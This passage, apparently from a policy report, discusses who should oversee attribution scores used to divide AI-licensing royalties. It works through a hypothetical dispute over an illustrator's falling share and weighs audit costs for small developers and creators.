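Specialist vendors have expertise that a small collecting society could not build for itself. SOCAN (2026) has recognised Musical AI as an approved technology partner and will work with it on guidelines for using attribution. Musical AI knows the technology well but also sells it, so someone else should decide whether the guidelines are strict enough.

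A public body is better suited to keeping a register or hearing appeals than to calculating millions of scores. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a summary of its March 2026 resolution, proposes that the EU Intellectual Property Office keep the list of works whose owners have refused AI training. The office could keep that list without measuring influence.

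Court-appointed experts can get evidence that members of the public cannot. *RepoMark* (2025) presents a method that uses the probabilities behind a model's answers to detect whether the model was trained on marked computer code. Commercial services usually hide these probabilities, but a court could order a developer to provide them. However, an expert costs too much for a quarterly dispute over a few hundred euros.

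No single operator does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer should keep the records, and an independent vendor should calculate the scores under a contract with the collecting society. A public auditor should be able to inspect both. Appeals could go to an ombudsman like the one Bennett and colleagues propose, and courts could hear only large claims and disputed points of law. This arrangement costs more than letting the developer do everything, and it still depends on a legislature giving the auditor enough power.

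### One dispute, from the report to the decision

Suppose an illustrators' society licenses 20,000 pictures to an image developer. Each quarter, the developer pays a fixed €50,000 for the pictures its users generate, and the society divides the money according to each licensed picture's influence score. The licence says that if the scores are unreliable, the society will divide the money equally among all registered pictures instead. Stim's rules contain a similar fallback, based on how the AI service used the works in training.

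In spring, an independent vendor credits Varga's 400 registered pictures with 4 per cent of the total, and she receives €2,000. The developer updates its model, and in summer her share falls to 1 per cent, or €500. In the vendor's published tests, the error is usually no more than one percentage point. Errors of that size in both estimates could explain a fall of two points, but her share fell by three, so the licence entitles her to a review.

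The vendor reviews the result first, and decides only whether it followed its own procedure. It checks the list of pictures, the model version and the calculation, then repeats the summer run and again gets 1 per cent. This rules out a clerical error, but the vendor has no authority to declare its own method reliable.

The society then decides who owns the pictures. Varga's former publisher produces a contract showing that it bought the copyright in 60 of them. The society reassigns those 60 to the publisher, and Varga's claim now covers 340. If she disputed the contract, a court would have to interpret it.

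A public auditor handles the technical question. The developer's training records show that both versions of the model were trained on all 400 pictures, so the fall cannot be due to any of them being removed. The auditor runs the same prompts through both versions and applies a second attribution method, which gives the 400 pictures a share of 3.8 per cent before the update and 3.6 per cent after. Three illustrators who don't know which version made which picture see about the same resemblance to Varga's style in both sets.

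Resemblance does not prove influence, and the second method could be wrong too. The auditor therefore reports that the update changed the first method's scores much more than it seems to have changed the pictures, but does not say that 4 per cent was correct. The auditor also makes no finding of dishonesty. The developer had little to gain, because it owed €50,000 however the society divided the money.

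An ombudsman who is independent of all the parties reads the report and hears their replies. The developer says the update was an ordinary improvement. The ombudsman accepts this, but under the licence, all that matters is whether the scores were reliable, and the evidence shows that they were not. The equal-share rule therefore applies, at €2.50 per picture. Varga receives €850 and the publisher €150.

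The ombudsman has to apply the decision to the whole quarter. If the society paid equal shares only to the people who gained from them, it would run out of money. Some illustrators must therefore repay part of what they received, probably through deductions from later payments. They should have a chance to object before the ombudsman decides.

Varga may still have lost money. At the spring rate, 340 of the 400 pictures would have earned about €1,700 if all were equally influential. Nobody can establish that she was owed that much, so her payment is defensible rather than accurate. Either side could ask a court to review the decision. If one of her portrait clients objected to the use of their own face, the data protection authority would handle the complaint, whatever the ombudsman decided about royalties.

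### The burden on small developers and small creators

Oversight has fixed costs, which are hardest for the smallest participants to bear. A €20,000 annual audit would take 10 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earned €200,000, but 0.02 per cent if it earned €100 million. The British government's impact assessment, which Kochetkov quotes, accepts that small companies will have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply with new rules. A small developer might respond by buying access to a large company's model, which would entrench large companies, as EFF feared A.B. 412 would do.

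Some of the burden is avoidable. A company that adapts an existing model should document only the data it adds, while the original developer is responsible for the rest. Published error rates and outside audits of attribution scores should be compulsory only when someone uses the scores to divide money or accuse a company. A developer that pays for an ordinary collective licence with equal shares would not need an attribution tool.

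*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows that detailed auditing does not depend on the largest companies. It describes a language model released with its training data, its training recipe and software that lets anyone repeat a single training step and check that the result matches exactly. Checking the whole run on ordinary computers is not feasible, so the designers created a system for sharing the work among many people. But they planned for auditing from the beginning and published their data, and a developer with licensed or private material may be unable to publish it.

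For small creators, the cost of checking scores can use up the royalties. If the audit in Varga's case cost €5,000, it would not have made sense for her to pay for it to recover a few hundred euros. Shared across all 20,000 pictures, it would cost 25 cents per picture, or €85 for her 340. That is bearable once, but the same audit every quarter would take a tenth of the pool, or half of a €10,000 pool. Small pools should use equal shares and spend nothing on influence scores.

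Removing oversight would not make things easier for small creators either. In a survey cited in the British assessment, 22 per cent of artists said AI developers had used their work for training, and 63 per cent were unsure. The U.S. Copyright Office expects licensing deals to overlook smaller copyright owners or offer them worse terms. Large publishers can hire experts and negotiate for access, while an illustrator with 340 pictures depends on rules that make the developer keep records and let someone else inspect them. Brando argues that developers operating at industrial scale should invest in making their models auditable, rather than leave rightsholders and public institutions to carry the burden alone.
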